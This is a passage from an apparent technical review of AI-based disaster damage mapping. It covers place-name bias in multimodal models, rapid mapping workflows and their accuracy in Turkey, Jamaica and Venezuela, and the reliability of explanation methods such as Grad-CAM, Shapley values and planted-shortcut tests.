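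Developers can easily copy the method Chen and colleagues used. They run each image with no name, with the true name and with a control name, then report how much the answers change. This takes a few extra queries per image and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### What the internal analysis added

The controlled input test detected and measured the fault in all 27 models, including the proprietary ones. It could not show whether the name made a model process the image badly or changed the answer after the model had processed the image correctly. Chen and colleagues investigated this in ten open-weight models, using methods related to the explanation methods discussed later.

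Simple classifiers, called linear probes, were trained on the models' internal values to separate damaged scenes from intact ones. The probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.86 whether or not the models were given the place and month. The information about damage was therefore still present when a model gave a wrong answer, although a probe does not show whether the model used it.

The team then blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of a request when processing later parts, so that nothing after the place and month could draw on them. In the nine models where these details had raised false alarms, the false-alarm rate fell from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% measured when the request left them out. Blocking attention only where the model produces its answer changed the rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. The place name therefore affects the answer mainly through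 the words of the question, in the middle layers of the network. Better image processing alone would probably not remove the effect.

The internal measurements also showed that counting changed answers understates the name's influence. Including the place and month raised the odds of "yes" on 80.5% of the intact scenes but changed the answer from "no" to "yes" on only 22.0%. On many of the other scenes, the models still answered "no", but by a smaller margin.

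## What can be checked once a disaster has struck?

Just after a disaster, nobody has labelled images of it yet, and responders want a map within hours. A team can still label a few hundred buildings in the new images and score the map against those labels. The score measures the map's accuracy for this disaster rather than earlier ones, but it can't reveal damage that the images don't show. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, one automated map showed only 59% of the damage that inspectors found on the ground.

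### A rapid workflow, step by step

Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, describe how Microsoft's lab mapped the tornado damage in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. The lab's HASTE platform now lets analysts do similar work without writing code. A team following this approach would take these steps:

1. Get a sharp image from after the disaster and building outlines from a public map. Treat each satellite pass as a separate scene, because the light, camera angle and cloud differ.
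2. Pick buildings at random, label them as damaged or undamaged, and set them aside for scoring.
3. Label about 100 other examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings for training.
4. Adapt a pretrained network to these examples, run it on the whole scene and calculate the damaged share of each building.
5. Score the result against the buildings from step 2. If it is poor, add training labels and repeat.
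6. Have an analyst review the map and mark buildings under cloud as unknown.
7. Publish the map with its image date, its score and a list of the damage it cannot show.

Repeated scoring in the fifth step gradually tunes the model to one set of labels, so the team should also score it once on a second random sample.

HASTE also offers a faster way to adapt a model. A pretrained vision network converts each building into a list of numbers, and the analyst labels a few buildings by clicking on them. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then rescores the buildings in view within seconds. In Robinson and colleagues' tests on xBD, the best versions reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84 with 1% of the available labels, typically a few dozen buildings per disaster. A conventional network trained on the same share reached 0.77. With 10% of the labels, the best version reached 0.91, while the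 conventional network reached 0.88 with all of them. These results may not hold in an emergency, because building outlines fit the xBD images better than they fit most response images.

*Building Damage Assessment After a Natural Disaster in Emergency Contexts* (Bouchard, 2021) describes a similar approach, developed with the World Food Programme. Most of the training takes place before the disaster, on images of earlier ones. Adapting the model to the new disaster then takes less than a tenth as many labeled samples as mapping the damage by hand.

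### From one general model to one model per disaster

Microsoft and the Netherlands Red Cross first tried to build a single fast model for all disasters. In *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery* (2022), Gholami, Robinson and colleagues reported that the model took 3.8 seconds to process a pair of images, compared with 246 seconds for the winning xView2 entry. Its damage F1 was 0.60 on a random split and 0.56 when they held out the Joplin tornado, but only 0.06 when they held out the Nepal floods. Training the damage classifier on floods alone raised the Nepal score to 0.14.

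Gholami and colleagues argue that speed matters more than accuracy, because trained inspectors still have to visit buildings and the map only has to provide broad estimates. This argument is reasonable when a model makes moderate errors, but not for the Nepal result, where the F1 score for destroyed buildings was 0.02.

The lab trained a model specifically for the tornado that struck Rolling Fork on 24 March 2023, using only 153 labelled examples. A satellite photographed the town the next day, and on 26 March the lab gave the American Red Cross damage estimates for 1,347 buildings. The lab later checked the damage map in two ways, counting a building as flagged if the model marked any part of it as damaged.

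| Reference labels | Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People looking at the satellite image | 250 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Red Cross field data, major damage or destroyed | 830 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Red Cross field data, destroyed only | 830 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Compared with the field data, the image labels overstated precision by about 10 points and understated recall by about 6. Some of this difference may come from the choice of buildings or from errors in matching the Red Cross's addresses to building outlines.

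The two rows of field results also show a problem that can't be seen in the overall recall of 0.80. Of every 100 flagged buildings, about 84 were destroyed and 2 had major damage. The recall figures imply that there were about 93 destroyed buildings and 14 with major damage for every 100 flags. The model therefore found 90% of the destroyed buildings but only about one in seven of those with major damage. This map would have been little help to a responder looking for damaged houses that people might still be living in.

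### How many buildings does someone have to check?

Suppose an analyst checks a random sample of *n* flagged buildings and finds that a share *p* of them are really damaged. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a share, is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

If checks find that 40 of 50 flagged buildings are damaged, the measured precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. If they find that 160 of 200 are damaged, the interval is 74% to 85%. Checking four times as many buildings roughly halves the interval's width. Fifty checks are enough to reveal when most of a map's flags are wrong, but too few to tell a precision of 70% from one of 85%.

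Checking only the buildings a model flags as damaged doesn't reveal the damaged buildings it missed. To estimate recall, an analyst also has to sample the unflagged buildings, where damage is rare. Suppose a model flags 700 of a town's 10,000 buildings and 560 of those flags are right, a precision of 80%. The analyst checks 200 of the 9,300 unflagged buildings and finds two that are damaged, which suggests about 93 misses in total and a recall of 86%. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged buildings that are damaged runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, or from about 26 to 332 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 63% to 96%. An analyst with time for only a few hundred checks can measure precision fairly well but usually not recall.

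The formula assumes a random sample and correct labels. An analyst who checks only the streets around one collapsed hotel will get a misleading result, even if those streets have many buildings.

### HASTE after a hurricane and a cyclone

HASTE's reports include precision, recall and an estimate of the total number of damaged buildings. Robinson and colleagues give results for Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica in October 2025 and Cyclone Gezani in Toamasina, Madagascar, in February 2026. People produced the reference labels by looking at images.

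| Area | Recall | Precision | Estimated damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River, Jamaica | 96% | 82% | 31,000 (26,000 to 37,000) |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica | 86% | 71% | 18,000 (15,000 to 20,000) |
| St Elizabeth, Jamaica (aerial images) | 76% | 91% | 20,000 |
| Toamasina, February | 97% | 79% | 23,000 |
| Toamasina, March | 83% | 87% | 13,000 |

Recall varied by 20 points between scenes from the same hurricane, even though the lab used the same method to train a separate model for each scene. A score from one part of a disaster area is therefore a poor substitute for a local check in another.

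Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in Black River, leaving 45,000 visible. The estimate of 31,000 damaged buildings is 62% of those large enough to assess, which implies that about 50,000 were large enough. That is more than the satellite could see, so the estimate seems to include some buildings hidden by cloud. If so, it relies on the assumption that damage was as common under the cloud as elsewhere, and the interval would not cover an error in that assumption.

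In Toamasina, the model marked many buildings as damaged in February and undamaged in March. The second assessment covered a smaller area, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the lab also finds the difference when it matches individual buildings. Repairs, clean-up, a change in what the images showed, or an error in either map could explain it. Without field visits, nobody can tell how much of the apparent recovery was real.

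### Venezuela: fast maps, volunteers and gaps

Two days after the Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026, Sanchez (2026) reported in *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* that Microsoft had already analysed more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar. The lab's full map was made from five optical scenes and covered about 210 square kilometres. According to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which cites a Microsoft report, Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used the analysis to decide which areas to help first.

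Robinson and colleagues give no precision or recall for this map. The official inspections of residential buildings may now allow a building-by-building comparison.

About 600 volunteers took part in the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's check within four days, according to the team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*. They looked only at areas that at least one of two models had flagged, so their votes could remove false alarms but not find damage that both models had missed. They could answer "damaged" or "not sure", but not "undamaged", so an "uncertain" area on the checked map may be one that most volunteers thought was intact.

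Voting helps most when people make unrelated mistakes. If five volunteers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly marking an intact area as damaged, the chance that at least three do so is only 5.8%. But if all five see the same misleading shadow, voting does little to prevent the error. HOTOSM warns in its list of lessons that several people can be wrong together and that conflicting votes are hard to interpret. It recommends publishing such maps only with caveats and combining remote checks with field data.

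Some places had no damage map to check. In the forum thread *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a volunteer compared 109 populated places on the La Guaira coast with the areas that Microsoft, Copernicus and a HOTOSM mapping project had covered. Forty-two were outside all of these areas. HOTOSM's damage layers included Naiguatá, one of the 42, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. New satellite images later covered 29 of the 46 gaps found on this coast and a second one. An accuracy score applies only to mapped places, so it does not reveal such gaps, and a coordinator may mistake a blank area for an undamaged one.

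The United Nations Development Programme used satellite images and computer models to make an early estimate of the debris. Qehaja (2026), in *Better crisis data, faster recovery*, describes how drone surveys and engineers' inspections then refined the analysis. The estimate nearly doubled, to 2.1 million tonnes.

### When maps of the same disaster disagree

The 2023 earthquakes in Turkey offer the best comparison of maps with ground surveys, because the Turkish environment ministry published damage grades for about 1.3 million buildings. Voelker, Milillo and colleagues (2024), in *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes*, compared maps from Copernicus, Microsoft and radar satellites with the ministry's data and their own field survey. They concluded that the satellite maps disagreed with each other and that measuring each method's accuracy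 would still need extensive validation data.

*Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025) scored damage maps against a very large set of ground observations. Its radar maps had an F1 of 0.47, while three maps based on sharp optical images scored 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. The optical maps included work by both a machine learning model and human interpreters, so replacing the model with experts would not have brought the optical scores up to the radar score. The researchers were testing their own radar maps, and an F1 of 0.47 is still too low for judging single buildings. But their maps correlated strongly with the ground data for areas of about a square kilometre and larger, which directly supports using coarse maps to choose neighbourhoods, at least for this earthquake.

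The 59% figure comes from *Complementarity of field and remote sensing based damage assessments*, which compared the Netherlands Red Cross's automated map with the ministry's inspections. People who studied images from April found 24% more damage than the automated map had found in February. If that is a relative increase, they still found only about 73% of the inspectors' total.

*Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared Microsoft's map with one from Google at 492 hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies. Microsoft's map marked 51 as damaged and Google's marked 21. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.32.

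Each map found only three of the seven damaged hospitals and dialysis centres, a recall of 43% with a 95% interval of 10% to 82%. Microsoft's map found all three damaged hospitals, which people had identified from satellite images, but none of the four damaged dialysis centres, which a Turkish medical institute had reported from the ground. Four buildings are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with a map that agrees with what people see from above and misses other damage.

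Ramachandran and colleagues also tried marking a facility as damaged if it lay in a badly hit area of 0.125 square kilometres. With this rule, Microsoft's map flagged five of the seven damaged facilities, but the share of undamaged facilities it correctly left unflagged fell from 94% to 87%.

In Jamaica the maps appeared to agree much better. UNOSAT used a Google model to score more than 385,000 buildings after Hurricane Melissa. UN Global Pulse, which leads the project, reports an r² of 0.84 to 0.94 between the model's maps and those of human analysts. A high r² means that two maps rank areas by damage in much the same way, but they can still show different amounts of damage. If the model reported half of the analysts' damage in every area, r² would still be 1. The analysts also worked from images, so they and the model could miss the same damage.

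The sharpest conflict was in Caracas, where HOTOSM's model flagged 13,827 buildings, 246 of them as destroyed, but the Sentinel-1 radar analysis that HOTOSM lists beside it detected no damage. Either the radar analysis missed every destroyed building or all 246 of the model's "destroyed" grades were wrong. Radar had done better than optical images in Turkey, so no rule about which sensor to trust would have shown which result was right.

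On the Venezuelan coast, HOTOSM's model flagged 14% of the buildings in La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda, and Microsoft flagged 12% over roughly the same stretch, but the two defined damage differently. More than three quarters of HOTOSM's flags were for minor damage. Without them, its share falls to 3%.

There is much less to compare for the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. MIMU's *Conclusion of Copernicus EMS Activation* gives a Copernicus estimate of 17,843 affected buildings across 57 mapped areas. Newsday reported that Microsoft built a model specifically for Mandalay, because disasters and satellite images vary too much for a standard model to work. Neither source compares the two maps.

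Agreement between maps helps set priorities, and HOTOSM considers an area more likely to be damaged if several sources flag it. But two optical maps can agree because both miss the same damage. Disagreement is often more informative, since it shows a coordinator where to send a drone or an inspector first.

### Confidence scores and alarms for unfamiliar images

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its output is right. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the buildings that the model labels as damaged with a score of 0.8 are damaged. Developers can check calibration only on labelled disasters, and the scores may not be calibrated on a new one. The damaged share of a building's outline is also easy to mistake for a probability. A house that has lost one corner of its roof may have a share of 0.2, although it is certainly damaged.

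Out-of-distribution alarms, like the "area of applicability" described for flood maps, warn when new data lie too far from the training data, often based on a network's internal features. Such an alarm could catch a wrong sensor setting or an unfamiliar type of roof, but it may also go off for nearly every new disaster, including those the model maps well. It would probably miss a building with a collapsed ground floor and an intact roof, because that building looks like thousands of undamaged ones in the training set.

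There is little evidence that uncertainty measures or out-of-distribution alarms can flag a bad disaster map. Confidence scores were poor at filtering out the false alarms that place names caused in multimodal language models. The reports on HASTE and on Rolling Fork include no test of an out-of-distribution alarm. Where scenes overlapped in Venezuela, HASTE recorded disagreements between their results as a measure of uncertainty for each building, but Robinson and colleagues do not report how often HASTE was wrong about those buildings.

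Researchers could test this with existing data by holding out each of the 14 BRIGHT disasters in turn, recording the alarm's reading before looking at the labels, and checking whether the highest readings occurred for the disasters with the worst maps. Until someone shows that they do, a random sample of local labels is much better evidence because it measures the errors directly.

### What outside bodies require

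Authorised users request rapid maps from Copernicus, and the EU's Emergency Response Coordination Centre assesses whether the service can meet each request. Less urgent requests can take up to 48 hours, according to Telespazio (2025). The Joint Research Centre publishes a product manual with a section on quality control. It also assessed the quality of all the Copernicus damage maps for the Turkish earthquakes, according to *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning*. *The Copernicus EMS Validation service* (Donezar-Hoyos, Albizua-Huarte and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate service for validating emergency maps. Checks made within hours must rely largely on images, because field inspections take weeks.

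Copernicus analysts grade buildings as "no visible damage", "possibly damaged", "damaged" or "destroyed". *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* points out that "possibly damaged" expresses the annotator's uncertainty rather than a definite physical state. Anyone reporting a total that includes these buildings should therefore state that it does.

The International Working Group on Satellite-based Emergency Mapping, a voluntary association of mapping organisations, publishes guidelines that include advice on grading building damage. The guidelines have no legal force. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) sets out an international good-practice protocol for land-cover maps in general. A disaster-mapping team could adapt this protocol.

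The EU's AI Act is binding, but how it applies to damage maps is unclear. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to dispatch emergency first responders or to set priorities among dispatches, and it does not mention satellite maps. A model that a European rescue service uses to rank districts for search teams would plausibly be high-risk, while a model for estimating debris probably would not. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. This exemption might cover a map that an analyst reviews before anyone acts on it. A map that an American lab makes for responders in Venezuela would normally fall outside the Act.

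High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to this category from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

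## What do explanation methods show about a model, and how far can they be trusted?

Explanation methods can point a developer towards a fault in a model, but their results also depend on the method's settings and on how much an object stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested five common methods on photographs with a planted watermark. All five highlighted the watermark nearly as strongly when it had been useless in training as when it had helped the model tell the classes apart.

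### What people use explanations for

*Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods in remote sensing and lists several reasons for using them, including scientific insight, judging trustworthiness and debugging. For disaster maps, the main uses are learning about the hazard, persuading users and finding faults in the model.

A hydrologist might study a flood model's explanations to learn which kinds of terrain tend to flood. This is research on floods, and it assumes the model is accurate. A vendor might show a rescue coordinator a heatmap to increase her trust in the flood map. But a convincing heatmap can accompany a wrong map, so her confidence is not evidence that the map is safe to use. A developer looking for faults checks whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a blank corner of the image or a stripe left by the sensor.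 Of these uses, only the developer's is a form of assurance, because it is the only one that can produce evidence against the model.

Ordinary tests can miss such faults. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that validation and test sets often contain the same misleading links as the training data, so a model that uses a shortcut keeps its high score. An explanation might expose the shortcut without new labels, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. Few researchers check this. Höhl and colleagues reviewed about 200 remote sensing publications, and only 16 of them tested their explanations with numerical measures, according to Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*.

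### Hiding part of the image

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. The software covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

relevance of a patch = f(image) − f(image with the patch covered).

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's score falls. If covering a hot spot lowers a fire score from 0.90 to 0.30, the hot spot gets a value of 0.60. If covering a nearby field lowers the score to 0.89, the field gets 0.01. The user sees these values as a heatmap in which the hot spot stands out. A related method, LIME, hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

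One way to explain a model's output is to cover part of an image and measure how the score changes, but the result depends on what fills the covered patch. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a farmland image with a black square, the model's score for farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Black is a common choice, but it sets the pixels to zero, which has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and a model may react unpredictably to a patch unlike anything in its training data.

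### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter. For pixel *i*, this is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network, whereas occlusion takes one run per patch.

Gradients can miss an obvious cause when the score has levelled off. Suppose a fire score equals a pixel's scaled heat up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything hotter. At a heat of 2, slightly more heat doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the fire appears dark on the gradient map.

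Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *b*, often black, to the real image *x*:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole score. The values for all pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), so the result depends on the baseline b. A pixel that matches the baseline gets zero even if it matters to the prediction. With a black baseline, dark water in a radar image could therefore get almost no credit for a flood prediction.

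Grad-CAM works with a network's feature maps, which are internal grids that record where the network has detected a pattern. It usually uses the last convolutional layer. Each feature map A_p gets a weight w_p, the average gradient of the score over all positions in that map, and the heatmap is

max(0, Σ_p w_p × A_p).

The software stretches this small grid over the image, so the user sees smooth coloured patches. If the network has shrunk a Sentinel-1 image by a factor of 32, each cell covers 320 metres on the ground, which blurs a narrow river or a thin stripe. Averaging the gradients can also hide objects. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one.

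### Shapley values and a striped image

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Here the team members are the model's inputs and the payoff is its score. For an input *g* out of a full set *F*, the value is

φ_g = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with g) − f(S) ],

where the sum covers every combination *S* of the other inputs. In words, it is the average change in the score when *g* joins the others, over all possible orders of joining.

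Suppose a fire detector responds to infrared heat and also, because of a flaw in its training data, to striping from the sensor.

| Inputs present | Fire score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Heat only | 0.5 |
| Striping only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Heat adds 0.4 if it comes first (0.5 − 0.1) and 0.5 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.4), an average of 0.45. Striping adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

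Striping, an artifact, is therefore responsible for 44% of the rise, which should worry anyone assessing the detector. The table shows that striping alone gives a score of 0.4, which causes a false alarm if the threshold is 0.35 but not if it is 0.45. The value of 0.35 attributed to striping isn't enough to work this out. A developer who can add stripes to images without fire can test directly whether striping causes false alarms.

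The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four runs, and the 13 bands of Sentinel-2 need 8,192. Lee and Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, reduce the number of runs by grouping bands. Radar, visible light and near-infrared make three groups, which need only eight runs. They fill a missing group with its average value and assume that the groups are independent. They warn that the results are approximate, and they rely on the ranking of the groups rather than the exact values.

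### Relevance propagation and concepts

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. At the input, the relevance forms a heatmap.

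Because the total relevance stays fixed, large areas look less important than small ones. In one image that Klotz and colleagues examined, farmland and urban land had similar scores, but the highest pixel relevance was 0.02 for the farmland and 0.18 for the smaller urban area. A wide flood could look fainter than a pond for the same reason.

A heatmap shows where a model's evidence lies but not what kind of evidence it is. Concept-based methods try to describe the evidence in terms people recognise. In one approach, TCAV, the developer collects examples of a concept, such as striping, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images using the network's internal values. TCAV then measures how much the model's score changes as those values move towards the concept.

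Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, use a different approach, which does not need a list of concepts in advance:

1. They treat each feature map in one layer as a concept and use LRP to measure its relevance to a prediction.
2. They group the training predictions that rely on similar concepts. The centre of each group is a prototype, or typical case.
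3. They compare each new prediction with the nearest prototype and flag it as an outlier if it uses concepts in an unusual way.
4. To show what a concept means, they display the training images in which it was most relevant.

Heydari and colleagues used only drone images of the flooded Ahr Valley in Germany, not satellite images. One network outlined floodwater and another detected cars. The car detector's predictions formed four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group contained 11% of the training samples, and the detector used concepts very differently for these cars than for the average car. The researchers therefore suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group.

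In the main example from what Heydari and colleagues call a pilot study, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The explanation method flagged the detection as an outlier because the detection relied unusually heavily on the concept "white vehicle side windows". The explanation describes the likely cause of a real error in useful terms, but this is a single example. Heydari and colleagues do not report how many of the detector's errors the method flags or how many correct detections it also flags. Without those two numbers, a flag is of little use to a responder.

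### When the output is a mask

Researchers designed most of these methods for models that give an image one label. A flood model labels every pixel, so a 512 by 512 tile has 262,144 outputs, and the user has to choose which ones to explain.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, adapt occlusion to radar flood maps by choosing an attribution area, usually all the pixels the model mapped as water. They cover a patch of the image and measure how much the average probability of water falls across the uncovered pixels in the attribution area. If covering a patch lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.84, the patch's relevance is 0.06. If the average rises, the relevance is negative, which suggests that the patch was misleading the model.

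Leaving out the covered pixels prevents the patch from dominating its own score, but the heatmap then measures only a patch's effect on its surroundings. It misses the effect of a pixel's own darkness, which is probably the main reason the model classifies that pixel as water.

Lee and Li instead calculate a Shapley value for every group of bands at every pixel. The user sees the flood map beside a second map, which colours each pixel by the group that contributed most. The second map shows which data the model used at each place but not which neighbouring pixels influenced the prediction there.

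### How settings change a heatmap

Schlegel and Hänsch trained a U-Net on the hand-labelled tiles of Sen1Floods11 and explained its maps using three patch sizes and five ways of filling the patch. The heatmaps changed considerably with these settings, even though the model and images stayed the same.

Filling patches with the lowest value in the image made land look important almost everywhere, because very low values look like water and each filled patch of land looked like a pond. Shuffling the pixels within a patch made the shoreline look important, because this mixes water and land at the edge. Filling patches with the average land value gave results that varied between scenes. Water supported the prediction in some scenes with a lot of water and counted against it in others.

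Large patches changed the prediction more but mixed water with land, so nobody could tell which had caused the change. Small patches gave finer maps but took much longer. Segments that followed the outlines of rivers and lakes showed individual features best.

A developer who tried only one of these settings could conclude that the network relies mainly on land, water or shorelines, depending on the setting.

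### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks a heatmap by removing the parts of the image that the heatmap marks as most important. If the heatmap is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important parts first.

These tests have the same problem as occlusion, because something has to replace the removed pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water, whatever had been there. They then replaced water with the average value of land, and land with the average value of water. The heatmaps made with the lowest value did badly, because the overlap between predicted and true water stayed near 0.8 until at least 60% of the regions had been replaced, and in some groups of scenes until about 90%. Where heatmaps made with the land average ranked water first, the overlap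 fell to about 0.3 after the first 10% to 30%.

That is weaker evidence for the second kind of heatmap than it appears. Any map that ranks water first is likely to pass, because replacing water with land removes what the network is supposed to find. Schlegel and Hänsch note that some pixel-shuffling maps may have passed for the wrong reason.

Repetition in satellite images also weakens the test. Klotz and colleagues removed the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest in a farmland image, and the score stayed at 0.98. With half the pixels removed, it was still 0.64, because the remaining fields were enough to recognise farmland. They recommend removing the least important pixels first and replacing them with average values.

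Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that different deletion tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of the tests they analyse are comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's score when the highlighted features are removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only those features are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score.

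Suppose a fire detector uses two similar heat bands and also responds to striping. Its score is 0.9 when both bands and the striping are present. One explanation highlights the first heat band, and another highlights the striping.

| Highlighted feature | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heat band | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Striping | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

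The striping explanation does better on comprehensiveness, because the second heat band makes up for the loss of the first, but the heat explanation does better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is simply correct and that the choice between them has to be justified for each use. The score with striping alone matters most to an assessor worried about false alarms, because it shows what the detector does when there is no heat.

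### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and made the heatmap again. If the new heatmap looks like the old one, the method can't be showing what the network learned.

Klotz and colleagues applied a later version of this check, along with nine other measures, to three satellite datasets. The table gives three of their results for BigEarthNet, a collection of Sentinel-2 images with land-cover labels. Higher scores are better. DeepLIFT is a method related to LRP that compares the image with a baseline. The last row gives the scores for a heatmap of random numbers.

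| Method | Deleting pixels | Deleting segments | Randomising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| LRP | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Random numbers | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Every explanation method beat random numbers on both deletion tests, though occlusion did so only narrowly when whole segments were deleted. On the weight test, LIME did no better than random numbers on any of the three datasets. LRP did no better on the dataset used here, but did slightly better on the other two.

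Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it is fast and scored well on many measures. They caution that a reliable measure isn't necessarily a valid one, since nobody knows the true explanation of a network's output. Their models assigned land-cover labels to whole images, so Grad-CAM may not rank as well for models that produce flood or damage masks.

### Agreement between methods

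Several explanation methods can highlight the same place and all be wrong, so their agreement does not confirm the explanation. Disagreement between them is still a warning sign.

Schlegel and Hänsch replaced image patches with five kinds of fill. Three of these, the average value of land, a value drawn from the surrounding pixels, and a patch taken from another image, produced similar heatmaps. Most of the pixels in the dataset are land, so all three usually replaced a patch with something like land. Their agreement is therefore little more informative than the result from any one of them.

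### Planted shortcuts

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to plant a known shortcut in the training data. Researchers add a mark to most training images of one class and check whether the explanation reveals it. They also need a second model, trained on images in which the mark does not help predict the class, because a method that highlights the mark for both models does not distinguish a faulty model from a sound one.

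Clark and colleagues included this comparison, using three sets of models. The first set trained on images with a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. The second trained with the watermark on half of the photographs of each animal, and the third trained without watermarks. The first set learned to rely on the watermark. Their ROC-AUC was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

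The explanations barely reflected this difference. In all three sets, they gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of the average pixel. In a comparison of the first two sets, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar pictures.

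In defence of the methods, a model may really use an uninformative watermark, for example to subtract it from the animal underneath. The heatmap would then be right about the model but would not help find a shortcut. The methods are harder to defend against another of the team's results. When the team stored the images with dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones, the models were about as accurate as before, but three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. For one of the three, integrated gradients, this happened only with models that had seen watermarks in training.

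The five methods were deconvolution, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of Shapley values and two versions of LRP. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion. In a smaller test, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a model to associate a white corner square with cars. On images with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap was on the square 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the brightest point was in the same place 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM, so the square's brightness can't explain why Grad-CAM usually pointed to that corner.

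Combining many heatmaps may help too. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) pooled LRP maps from models trained on images of horses and zebras, with watermarks on different shares of the images. When 25% of the training images had a watermark, its average importance rank was about 2.3, where 1 is the most important segment, although it changed the model's accuracy by only 3.6%. As the share increased further, the watermark's rank rose to about 1.5 and the change in accuracy grew to 50%. The test images were the same throughout, so the change in rank reflects what the models had learned.

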